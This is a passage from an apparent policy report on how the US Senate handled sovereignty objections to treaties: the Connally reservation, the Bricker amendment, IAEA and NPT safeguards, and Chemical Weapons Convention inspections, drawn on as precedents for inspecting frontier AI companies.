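The timing also helped, since the vote came less than three months after the war in Europe ended and while the war against Japan continued. The New York Times reporter James Reston called the vote "a first installment on an old debt", meaning the rejection of the League. The comparison shows that strong formal powers are not enough to make the Senate reject a treaty, but too much changed between 1920 and 1945 to tell which difference mattered most.

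### The Connally reservation

Senators were less trusting a year later, when they considered the International Court of Justice. Joining the UN did not oblige a state to appear before the Court whenever another state sued it. A state could accept that obligation, known as compulsory jurisdiction, by making a separate declaration. The United States did so in August 1946, but excluded disputes over matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States. An ordinary exclusion leaves the Court to decide which matters are domestic. On the Senate floor, Connally had added the words "as determined by the United States of America", which gave that decision to the American government. The committee he chaired had considered and rejected such a clause.

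The Connally amendment met the objection to outside judgment almost completely, but it also took away most of what the declaration had promised, because the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in cases where it chose not to object. Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the wording could be applied. *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* disputes a suggestion that the government could have classed its use of irritant gases and plant-killing chemicals in warfare as a domestic matter. The British judge Lauterpacht (1959) recorded in a dissenting opinion in *Interhandel* that the government did invoke the reservation when Switzerland sued over the Swiss company Interhandel. The Court dismissed that case on another ground, that Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts.

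Other states can also invoke a reservation like Connally's against the state that made it. In the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957, Norway relied on a similar French reservation to defeat a claim France had brought.

The United States later decided that even this protection was not enough. On 6 April 1984 it announced that its declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states. Three days later Nicaragua sued the United States for using military force, according to *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*. After the Court decided that it could still hear the case, the United States ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction in 1985.

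### Missouri v. Holland and the Bricker amendment

Some Americans had a different fear, that treaties would strengthen their own federal government. This fear dates from a Supreme Court case about migratory birds, which the Court decided a month after the last League vote.

In 1913 Congress tried to regulate the hunting of migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that it had no power to do so. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds. Congress passed a law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it. The state argued in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that a treaty could not give Congress a power that the Constitution had reserved to the states. If a treaty could do so, it warned, the president and Senate could control a state's health laws and elections, or even give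 its territory to a foreign power.

The Court upheld the law, with two justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties and lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry out valid ones. The Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states, therefore did not settle the matter. The birds crossed borders, so only national action together with another country could protect them. Holmes added that the treaty power had limits but did not specify them. He also remarked that treaties are supreme law when made "under the authority of the United States", whereas acts of Congress must follow the Constitution, and he left open whether the quoted phrase required anything more than following the correct procedure.

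That remark alarmed people who cared little about birds. If procedure was the only test, a treaty might override the Bill of Rights. The worry grew after 1945, when the UN began drafting agreements on human rights, a field that American states had largely governed through their own laws. Frank Holman, a former president of the American Bar Association, drafted a constitutional amendment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bricker Amendment*, and Senator John Bricker of Ohio championed it. Most versions contained three rules:

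- A treaty that conflicted with the Constitution would have no effect.
- A treaty could not give Congress powers that it otherwise lacked.
- Similar limits would apply to executive agreements, which presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds approval.

The second rule would have reversed *Missouri v. Holland*. It could also have made treaties harder to carry out, because the federal government would have needed the states' help wherever Congress could not legislate alone.

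President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican like Bricker, opposed the amendment because it would make international agreements harder for presidents to conclude. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Lyndon Johnson, helped him defeat it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Bricker Amendment*. In February 1954 a substitute by Senator Walter George of Georgia fell one vote short of two-thirds. It kept the first rule and required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could take effect as domestic law, but left out the rule that would have reversed *Missouri v. Holland*.

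The vote shows how widely senators distrusted the president's power to make agreements, but the country was further from changing its Constitution than the vote suggests, because the amendment still needed the approval of two-thirds of the House and three-quarters of the states. The Senate Judiciary Committee later approved another version, according to TIME's *The Constitution*, but the campaign faded after Bricker lost his seat in 1958. Senators raised related fears in 1957 when they debated the new atomic energy agency.

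### Reid v. Covert

The Supreme Court dealt with part of Bricker's complaint in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and Dorothy Smith had killed hers, an army officer, in Japan. Both women were civilians, but military courts tried them without a jury and convicted them of murder. The government argued that the law allowing these trials helped carry out its agreements with the two host countries.

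The Court had upheld the trials in 1956, but it agreed to hear the cases again and ruled for the women by 6 votes to 2. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free any branch of the government from the restraints of the Constitution. Only three other justices joined his opinion. Felix Frankfurter and John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result, but only for civilians on trial for capital crimes in peacetime, as Oxford University Press' *Reid v. Covert* notes. Black's statement about treaties therefore lacked a majority, though later courts have accepted it.

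Black distinguished *Missouri v. Holland* rather than overruling it. He reasoned that the bird treaty had not broken any specific prohibition in the Constitution, and added that the Tenth Amendment is no barrier to a valid treaty. His opinion therefore protected individuals but not the states, and the Court faced the states' complaint again in *Bond v. United States*.

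## The International Atomic Energy Agency and nuclear inspections

Foreign inspection was a minor issue in the fight over the League of Nations, but it became a central one after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. A reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium for a bomb, so a government's promise to use nuclear energy peacefully meant little unless outsiders could check it. The first American plan for international control of nuclear energy called for much more than inspection.

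### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to prepare the American position. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the committee thought inspection would be inadequate if national governments remained free to develop nuclear energy as they liked. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own, or control and operate, every activity that produces fissile material, meaning the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. The authority would license and inspect other nuclear work. Once it was operating effectively, the United States would stop making nuclear weapons and destroy those it had.

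Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, presented a version of this plan in June 1946. One of the authority's first tasks would have been to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control. Baruch added that the authority should be able to punish violators, and that no government should be able to veto its decisions.

The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban nuclear weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, with talks on controls to follow. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing, whereas Baruch's plan would have put the Soviet Union under outside control while the United States still had bombs.

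The commission held 200 sessions without resolving this, and no legislature voted on the plan. The veto was a serious obstacle because the Soviet government regarded agreement among the great powers as essential, but giving way on it would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had decided to build his own bomb days after the Americans used theirs, and Fischer doubts that he, or the rulers of many other countries, would have accepted such a large transfer of power.

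Congress might also have resisted. In July 1946, while the commission was still debating, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred exchanges of information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. The United States would almost certainly have needed new legislation to hand its weapons to an international authority.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a milder system, under which governments would run their own nuclear programmes and international inspectors would check them. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. Twenty years later they asked other countries to accept something similar, but exempted themselves and the other nuclear powers.

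### What the 1957 agency could do

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and it seemed too late to verify that no one was hiding a stock of weapons. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers contribute some of their fissile material to an agency that would distribute it for peaceful use. He recommended this plan partly because governments could start it without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection and control.

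The Soviet Union at first dismissed Eisenhower's proposal, and the United States began drafting the agency's statute with seven other countries, all allies or uranium producers. The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955 and joined them in February 1956. It pledged only 50 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 5,000 from the United States and 20 from Britain. The agency never became the bank of nuclear material Eisenhower had imagined, partly because many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly and decide for themselves who received American material.

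*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that 82 states took part in the conference that settled the agency's founding treaty, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956. The treaty (United Nations, *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957) required far less of states than Baruch had proposed. Members had to pay a share of the agency's costs, but they had to admit inspectors only if they received help through the agency or asked for safeguards, the agency's term for its checks against military use.

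Where safeguards did apply, inspectors had strong powers. Article XII gave them access "at all times to all places and data" as necessary to account for the material supplied. The host state could send officials with them as long as this did not delay the inspection. Other articles addressed sovereignty more directly by requiring the agency to show due regard for states' sovereign rights and forbidding its staff to disclose industrial secrets.

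The agency's approach to violators was the opposite of Baruch's. If inspectors found a breach, the agency's Board of Governors would report it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board could cut off assistance and ask for the agency's materials back, and the members could suspend the violator. Only governments or the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose further sanctions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, cautions anyone modeling an AI agency on the IAEA about this limit.

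India had argued for weaker safeguards in the negotiations. It attached a statement to its ratification complaining that if the agency inspected only countries that needed help, it would divide its members into smaller states subject to safeguards and great powers exempt from them. West Germany and Japan later made a similar complaint about a more demanding treaty.

### The Senate debate of 1957

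Eisenhower sent the Statute to the Senate on 22 March 1957. In his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*, he assured senators that the United States would not have to disclose secret information and would supply material for the agency's projects only as safeguards took effect.

The main resistance to the Statute came from Eisenhower's own party. *Time* reported mounting opposition among "Old Guard" Republicans, who feared a giveaway of atomic secrets and expected communist China to join and benefit. On 2 May Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, went through the objections with the president. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records the answers, several of which do not match the Statute.

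| Objection | Answer on 2 May | What the Statute provided |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty gives away American assets | It does not | Members decide how much material to offer and what information would be helpful |
| Other countries could develop nuclear weapons | They will anyway, and the treaty offers a way to start inspections | Inspectors check only the projects that the agency assists or that states submit |
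| Communist China could join | It would have to accept inspection, and the United States can leave at any time | Joining brings no inspection; a member can leave in the first five years only over an amendment |
| Soviet allies could obtain American material | The United States can direct its contributions to its treaty partners | A supplier can negotiate terms, but has no right to choose the project |
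| Members could amend the treaty against American interests | Amendments need two-thirds, and bind the United States only if it ratifies them | An amendment that two-thirds of members accept binds all of them, though any member unwilling to accept it can leave |

Senators also argued that the United States already had bilateral nuclear agreements and did not need an agency. Strauss replied that the agreements covered only some countries, and that many countries were under no inspection.

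The objection about spreading weapons technology was stronger than the others, and American officials had already debated it among themselves. Help with reactors would give more countries the knowledge and material to start a weapons programme, and nobody yet knew whether safeguards would work. John Hall of the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that the United States should go ahead, because otherwise other suppliers would provide the help instead and might care less about misuse. This is a sound argument for attaching inspections to nuclear exports, but the objection isn't really about sovereignty, since a country can fear that a treaty will help its rivals even if it keeps full control of its own affairs.

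The senators who worried about amendments raised a real sovereignty objection, and they read the text correctly. Article XVIII let two-thirds of the members bind the rest, so the Senate could approve an agency with limited powers and later find the country bound to a more powerful one. Three years earlier, the Bricker amendment campaign had shown how many senators distrusted international commitments made without their approval.

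The Foreign Relations Committee responded by adding a condition, despite protests from the State Department, according to Time's *Foreign-Aid Victory*. The president would have to submit every amendment to the Senate. If the agency's members adopted an amendment that the Senate had refused by a formal vote, the United States would leave the agency. Congress repeated the threat in the law authorising American participation. That authority ends if the Senate formally refuses an amendment, according to a copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile.

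On 18 June 1957 the Senate approved the Statute by 67 votes to 19, nine more than it needed. Eisenhower signed the ratification on 29 July, and Congress finished approving American participation on 20 August, according to ProQuest's *Eighty-Fifth Congress*.

The condition had almost no effect on other members, because it left the text and everyone's obligations unchanged. The State Department's worst fear was probably that the Senate would use it to pull the country out, which has not happened. In March 1962, senators voted 80 to 0 to approve a larger Board of Governors, in a single vote that also covered a change to the World Meteorological Organization's convention, according to Voteview. They approved a further amendment to the Statute by 97 to 0 in 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 732*.

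Venezuela shared the United States' worry. It signed on the understanding that no amendment would take effect for it until it had completed its own constitutional procedures, and that it would not have to appear before the International Court of Justice without its consent in each case.

The Statute also addressed the fear of being bound while rivals stayed free. It required 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so no single government could block it. By 19 July 1957 twenty states had ratified, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them, so the Statute came into force only when the others ratified ten days later.

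The Senate's 1957 vote shows that it was willing to let the United States join an inspection agency. The vote is little evidence of whether senators would admit inspectors, because the Statute did not require the United States to admit any. West Germany and Japan were the first large industrial countries that had to decide whether to admit inspectors throughout their civilian nuclear industries.

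### Why West Germany and Japan waited

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons and do not have to accept inspection. All others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those developed without outside help. The US Senate approved the treaty in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15, but the treaty did not require the United States itself to accept inspection.

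West German and Japanese companies hoped to sell reactors and fuel technology abroad, in competition with American, British and Soviet suppliers. They feared that an inspector with free access to a plant would learn how it worked and take the knowledge home, while their American competitors would face no such inspections. This fear was plausible, since the agency recruited its inspectors from many countries, including competing ones, and a duty of confidentiality is hard to enforce against someone who has gone back to work for his own government.

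Better inspection rules could not answer some wider objections to the treaty. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, compared it to a doubled Morgenthau Plan, the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian conservative leader, called it a new Versailles. Some Japanese conservatives did not want to permanently give up the option of nuclear weapons while China had them, and politicians in both countries complained that the nuclear powers had promised little disarmament in return.

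Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already had its own inspectors checking civilian nuclear material in West Germany, Italy, France and the Benelux countries. If the IAEA ran a separate inspection system, plants would face two sets of inspectors. As a nuclear power, France would be exempt from the IAEA's inspections, so the NPT threatened to split a system in which all six members had equal standing. The other five refused to ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to share the work. Article III of the NPT made such an arrangement possible by letting states conclude safeguards agreements together as well as individually.

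### Strategic points, an American offer and equal treatment

The IAEA opened negotiations on a model safeguards agreement to all its members in 1970, and West Germany and Japan took an active part. The agreement, which the Board of Governors approved in 1971, limited routine inspections to "strategic points" where inspectors can measure nuclear material as it enters, moves through or leaves a plant. The agency and the government would agree on these points after examining the plant's design. The operator keeps accounts of the material, and the inspectors compare them with their own measurements. They do not need to see the machinery in between if they can establish that as much material comes out as went in.

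The model agreement contained other protections:

- A government can refuse a particular inspector.
- It can require the agency to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the documents never leave.
- The agreement caps the amount of routine inspection at each plant, according to the quantity and type of material there.

These rules addressed the fear of espionage and let inspectors do most of their assigned job, which was to detect whether a state had diverted declared material. But inspectors who spend their time at agreed points in declared plants are unlikely to find an undeclared one. The agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely used them, and Iraq later exploited this weakness.

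The United States addressed the complaint about unequal burdens while the NPT was still under negotiation. On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the IAEA could apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The United States signed the resulting agreement with the IAEA in November 1977, the Senate consented in July 1980, and the agreement took effect on 9 December 1980.

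Under this voluntary offer, the United States gives the agency a list of eligible plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. It has inspected only a few, because checking for diversion makes little sense in a country that can lawfully have nuclear weapons, and its inspectors are needed elsewhere. The offer therefore did not equalise the burden of inspection, but it showed West German and Japanese companies that their American competitors could be inspected too. West Germany and Japan had ratified the NPT before the offer took effect, so Johnson's public promise seems to have been enough for them.

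Euratom and its non-nuclear members signed their agreement with the IAEA in April 1973. Euratom's inspectors kept their role, and the IAEA would verify their findings and avoid repeating their work where it could. Japan belonged to no regional inspection body but insisted on terms no less favourable than Euratom's. It built a national inspection system, and in return the agency agreed to rely on that system in a comparable way. Negotiators settled the main terms in early 1975, and the Japanese government then took the treaty to the Diet, where divisions in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party delayed it for another year.

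| Step | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the NPT | 28 November 1969 | 3 February 1970 |
| Parliament approved it | 20 February 1974 (Bundestag) | 24 May 1976 (Diet) |
| Ratified it | 2 May 1975 | 8 June 1976 |
| Safeguards agreement took effect | 21 February 1977 | 2 December 1977 |

The order of these dates suggests the inspection terms mattered, since each parliament acted only after negotiators had settled them. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified on the same day as West Germany. West Germany also had political reasons to join. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government signed within weeks of taking office because it wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which its predecessors had valued less. Both countries also depended on American military protection, and Fischer argues that security needs, more than controls on technology, determined which states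 gave up nuclear weapons. The inspection terms probably made ratification acceptable to industry and hesitant legislators, but would not have persuaded a government that wanted a bomb.

### The American Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at sites they had visited. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of equipment, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. This restores some of the access that inspectors lost in the 1970s, when West Germany and Japan negotiated limits on inspections. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets a host state cover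 sensitive equipment, for example, as long as inspectors can still resolve their questions.

The United States signed its Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, accepting the whole model text but adding a national security exclusion. The government can refuse to apply the protocol wherever this would give the agency access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. American officials decide when the exclusion applies, and the agency cannot overrule them. Countries without nuclear weapons get managed access but no such exclusion.

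The exclusion largely removes the objection that inspections could expose secrets, and it did little to weaken the protocol. Inspectors in most countries are looking for a hidden weapons programme, but the American weapons programme is lawful and well known. The United States joined mainly to persuade other countries to accept the protocol and to show that its own industry would bear some of the burden. The same clause would do more damage to a treaty meant to restrain the United States, because the excluded sites might be the ones where violations would occur.

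Even with this protection, the protocol did not take effect until 6 January 2009, more than ten years after signature. Nearly four years passed before President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002. The Senate consented on 31 March 2004, on condition that the administration prepare to use the exclusion and managed access and assess what inspectors might learn at sensitive sites. Congress passed the implementing legislation in December 2006. It requires the government to obtain a warrant if an owner does not consent to inspectors entering private premises, which deals with the constitutional problem of warrantless searches. Federal departments then took two more years to write regulations and prepare their sites.

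The Senate had the protocol for less than two of those ten and a half years. Most of the delay came from the executive branch and from the legislation needed to let inspectors onto private property.

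## The Chemical Weapons Convention and inspections of private industry

International inspectors visit ordinary private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including makers of pesticides and plastics, whereas nuclear inspectors check an industry that governments already supervise closely. The convention's industrial inspections cover the United States on the same terms as other members. The convention is the closest precedent, among treaties that states have accepted, for inspecting the companies that develop frontier AI.

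States began signing the convention in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors compliance and employs the inspectors. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises its work.

### From declarations to challenge inspections

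Verification begins with declarations. Companies report to their own government, which tells the OPCW which sites make or use certain chemicals, and in what quantities. The convention groups these chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a raw material for both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use in bulk to make plastics. Small quantities are exempt, so many American companies report nothing and others file a single page, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

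OPCW inspectors then make routine visits to some of the declared sites to check the declarations. The government gets 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant, and no plant of either type has to accept more than two inspections a year. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government and the OPCW normally agree in advance which areas and records the inspectors will see. Government officials escort the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escorts to clear up the inspectors' doubts and protect the company's confidential information.

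A challenge inspection can reach any site in a member state, whether or not the government has declared it:

1. A member state that suspects a violation names the site and gives its reasons to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of its members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
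3. The host government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
4. The host may propose a different perimeter around the site and negotiate over it while inspectors monitor vehicles leaving. It must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site, unless the host agrees to more, and then report to the council.

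Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the host to admit challenge inspectors, but only to establish facts relevant to the suspicion that prompted the inspection. The annex section *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows only inspectors whom the Director-General has designated for this work to take part.

Under the convention's managed access rules, a company can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and limit how many inspectors enter a room and for how long. If the host state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve any suspicion of a violation another way. For example, a company that refuses to show its recipe might let inspectors test a vessel for traces of nerve agent. The convention also lets the host state take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property rights, but the state may not use them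 to conceal a violation.

Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers challenge inspections the most significant part of the convention (Gade 2013), but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. In 2003 the United States accused Iran and Sudan of violations but declined to ask for an inspection, arguing that inspectors might find nothing and falsely clear them. The convention therefore offers good evidence of how companies and governments cope with routine inspections, but almost none of how they would react to a challenge inspection.

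### The vote that supporters withdrew in 1996

President George H. W. Bush's administration signed the convention a week before he left office, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. Republicans won control of the Senate a year later, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee still voted 13 to 5 in April 1996 to recommend approval, with 7 conditions and 11 declarations that appear in its report, *Senate Executive Report 104-33*.

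The full Senate planned to vote in mid-September, weeks before the presidential election. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate and a former Senate majority leader, then wrote to his successor that he doubted whether anyone could verify compliance and whether the most worrying states would join. Supporters were no longer sure they had the two-thirds majority they needed, so they postponed the vote.

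Helms argued that the convention would bind the United States while Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria stayed out and Russia cheated. *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997), a campaign text by the National Center for Public Policy Research, said anyone who expected the treaty to rid the world of chemical weapons was "whistling in the dark". Opponents also feared that inspectors would take trade secrets. They thought Articles X and XI, which encourage members to share protective equipment and trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, would help hostile governments build weapons.

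The complaint about rivals had some merit. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters and critics generally agreed that the OPCW could not detect all secret production or stockpiling. Later events also support the complaint. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and a year later someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, an attack the British government blamed on Russia.

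However, Congress had ordered the destruction of American chemical munitions in 1985, so the United States was going to give up these weapons with or without a treaty. By ratifying, it gave up some industrial privacy and the freedom to reverse that decision. A treaty that limited American AI companies would require the country to give up more, because it wants to keep their products.

### Why chemical companies supported inspections

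The main trade associations for chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers supported ratification and strongly endorsed the convention's confidentiality rules. Chemical companies had advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections, so they knew what the rules would mean in practice.

They also had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. If the United States had not joined by 29 April 1997, its exporters would have needed extra certificates to sell certain chemicals to members. After three years, members would have stopped trading some chemicals with them. Senator Paul Wellstone put the possible loss at up to $600 million in sales, according to the Congressional Record (1997). American negotiators had pushed for these restrictions to put pressure on hostile states. The trade rule that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would work in much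 the same way.

The estimated $600 million loss was a small share of American chemical exports, and the estimate came from the treaty's supporters, so the industry's confidence in the confidentiality rules probably mattered too. Companies that trusted the inspectors less might have accepted the loss rather than the inspections.

The treaty's start date also put pressure on senators. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which meant the treaty would enter into force 180 days later. Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The United States could indeed have joined later, but it would have had no seat on the first Executive Council and no American inspectors while the OPCW was settling its procedures.

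### The 28 conditions

In early 1997 the Clinton administration negotiated with Helms, Majority Leader Trent Lott and other senators. They agreed on 28 conditions but still disputed five others. On 17 April the Senate unanimously agreed to hold a vote, a decision Clinton welcomed in his *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote* (1997).

Helms had also campaigned to move the work of independent foreign-affairs agencies into the State Department. The day after the Senate's agreement, Clinton announced a plan to merge the department with two of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency. The timing suggests a bargain in which Helms stopped holding the treaty in his committee but remained free to vote against it.

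The resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted answered several sovereignty objections separately:

| Objection | Agreed condition |
|---|---|
| Other members could change the rules | An American representative votes at every amendment conference, and the Senate must approve any amendment |
| Inspectors could enter without a warrant | The government obtains a warrant if the owner refuses entry |
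| Inspectors could leak trade secrets | If a leak causes losses and the OPCW does not lift the employee's immunity, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the matter is resolved |
| Samples could reveal secrets abroad | No sample taken in the United States goes to a foreign laboratory |
| Other members could cheat | The president reports on compliance every year, and must seek a challenge inspection if he finds persuasive evidence of a threatening violation |
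| The treaty could help hostile states | The United States gives certain governments only medical antidotes and treatment |

The condition on amendments was particularly effective because a single opposing vote blocks an amendment to the convention. In 1957 senators had worried that two-thirds of the IAEA's members could bind the rest, but under this convention an American delegate could prevent that by attending and voting no. The condition on cheating was weaker than it looked, because a president who did not want a challenge inspection could avoid making the finding that required one.

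Article XXII of the convention forbids reservations to its articles. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* notes that the Senate claimed a constitutional right to make them anyway but did not use it. Most of the conditions the Senate attached to ratification were instructions to the president.

The five disputed conditions appear in Helms's resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (1997). They would have required that:

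- Russia ratify first, comply with earlier agreements and give up any chemical weapons capability.
- Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, China and every state that Washington listed as a sponsor of terrorism join first.
- The president bar all inspectors from state sponsors of terrorism and from countries that had recently broken American non-proliferation law.
- Members delete Article X and rewrite parts of Article XI.
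- American intelligence agencies have high confidence that they could detect one tonne of chemical agent within a year.

Four of the five conditions, all but the one on inspectors, would have kept the United States out of the convention on 29 April, and perhaps permanently. A supporter quoted in the Congressional Record (1997) turned the sovereignty argument against Helms. He said that letting hostile regimes decide when the United States could join "borders on a dangerous surrender of U.S. national sovereignty". He also warned that other countries would respond to a ban on inspectors by rejecting American ones. The Senate struck out all five conditions, each by a roll-call vote.

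Later ratifications suggest that this was the right decision for anyone who wanted the United States to join. The day after the Senate voted, Russia's lower house postponed ratification, citing the economy (RFE/RL, 1997), but Russia ratified that November. North Korea has never joined, so the second of the disputed conditions alone would have kept the United States out to this day.

### The vote of April 1997

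Dole announced on 23 April that he now supported the convention because the agreed conditions had met his concerns. Lott also voted for it, after receiving a letter in which Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used Articles X and XI to spread weapons technology. On 24 April the Senate gave its consent by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, and Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. Helms voted against. The United States ratified the convention the next day.

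During the debate, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan compared the vote with the Senate's fight over the League of Nations. He argued that Wilson could have brought the United States into the League by making modest concessions to Lodge, whereas Clinton had accepted 28 of 33 conditions. The two presidents did differ in their willingness to compromise, but Clinton also had advantages that Wilson lacked. Two Republican presidents had overseen much of the negotiation, and senior generals and the chemical industry supported the treaty.

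It is hard to tell how many votes the conditions won, because between September 1996 and April 1997 the election also passed, the deadline approached, Dole changed his position and Helms got his reorganisation. Still, the conditions probably gave hesitant Republicans a reason to vote yes, since Dole cited them when he endorsed the treaty.

### Warrants and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to enter private business premises without consent. A treaty cannot remove such a protection, as Justice Black wrote in *Reid v. Covert*. Companies that supported the convention were likely to admit inspectors voluntarily, but the United States had promised access to the others too.

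If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant, which American safety inspectors also use. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing by the owner if the site falls under a reasonable inspection scheme. For a challenge inspection, the Senate required a criminal search warrant, which needs probable cause to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. The U.S. Department of Commerce obtains and executes the warrants for commercial sites, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

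Administrative warrants hinder inspectors little. Requiring a criminal warrant could stop a challenge inspection, because the accusing government may have only a suspicion or may refuse to show its intelligence to an American court. The United States could then cite the convention's allowance for constitutional obligations, but would still have to offer other evidence that the site complied with the convention. Warrants fully answer the constitutional objection, but an American judge could decide whether inspectors enter a private site where another country alleges a violation. The same problem would arise if the owner of an AI company refused an inspection.

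### The 1998 law and its exceptions

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, about 18 months after ratification. Until then the government could not compel companies to report, so the United States was in breach of the treaty from the start. It submitted its first industry declarations only in 2000.

The law lets a company that loses trade secrets sue the US government for compensation. If the company makes an initial case that an inspector disclosed them, the government has to disprove the claim. An inspector whose leak costs the government money faces American sanctions for at least ten years, and so does any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. The law also bars the government from requiring companies to give up constitutional rights, such as the right to insist on a warrant, to get a contract.

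According to the Congressional Research Service, by November 2003 the government had prosecuted no one for unlawfully disclosing information obtained through work under the convention. This is mildly reassuring, although industrial espionage can go undetected.

Critics objected most to two other provisions. One lets the president deny any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", in the words of the U.S. Code. The convention contains no right to refuse, so a president who refused OPCW inspectors altogether would probably put the country in breach. By contrast, the American exclusion for nuclear inspections is lawful to use because it is part of an agreement with the IAEA.

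The other provision put into law the Senate's condition that samples stay in the United States. The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference. Sending samples to laboratories in other countries gives members a result that the host could not have influenced. The United States has designated laboratories, so inspectors can still get a competent analysis there, but a suspicious government would have to trust American scientists' findings about an American site.

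Critics argued that these exceptions undermined confidence in the inspections and gave other governments an excuse to copy them. Defenders could reply that an imperfect treaty with the United States in it was better than a stricter one without it. That reply is reasonable for the exceptions on samples and warrants, because both were among the 28 conditions before senators when they voted. It does not justify the president's power to refuse inspections, which Congress added after the United States had ratified the treaty. At most, that power may have been needed to get the implementing law through Congress.

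The practical damage has been small so far, partly by luck, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection that a president could refuse. If the United States ever accused another member and demanded entry, the accused government could cite the American law to justify refusing.

### Bond v. United States

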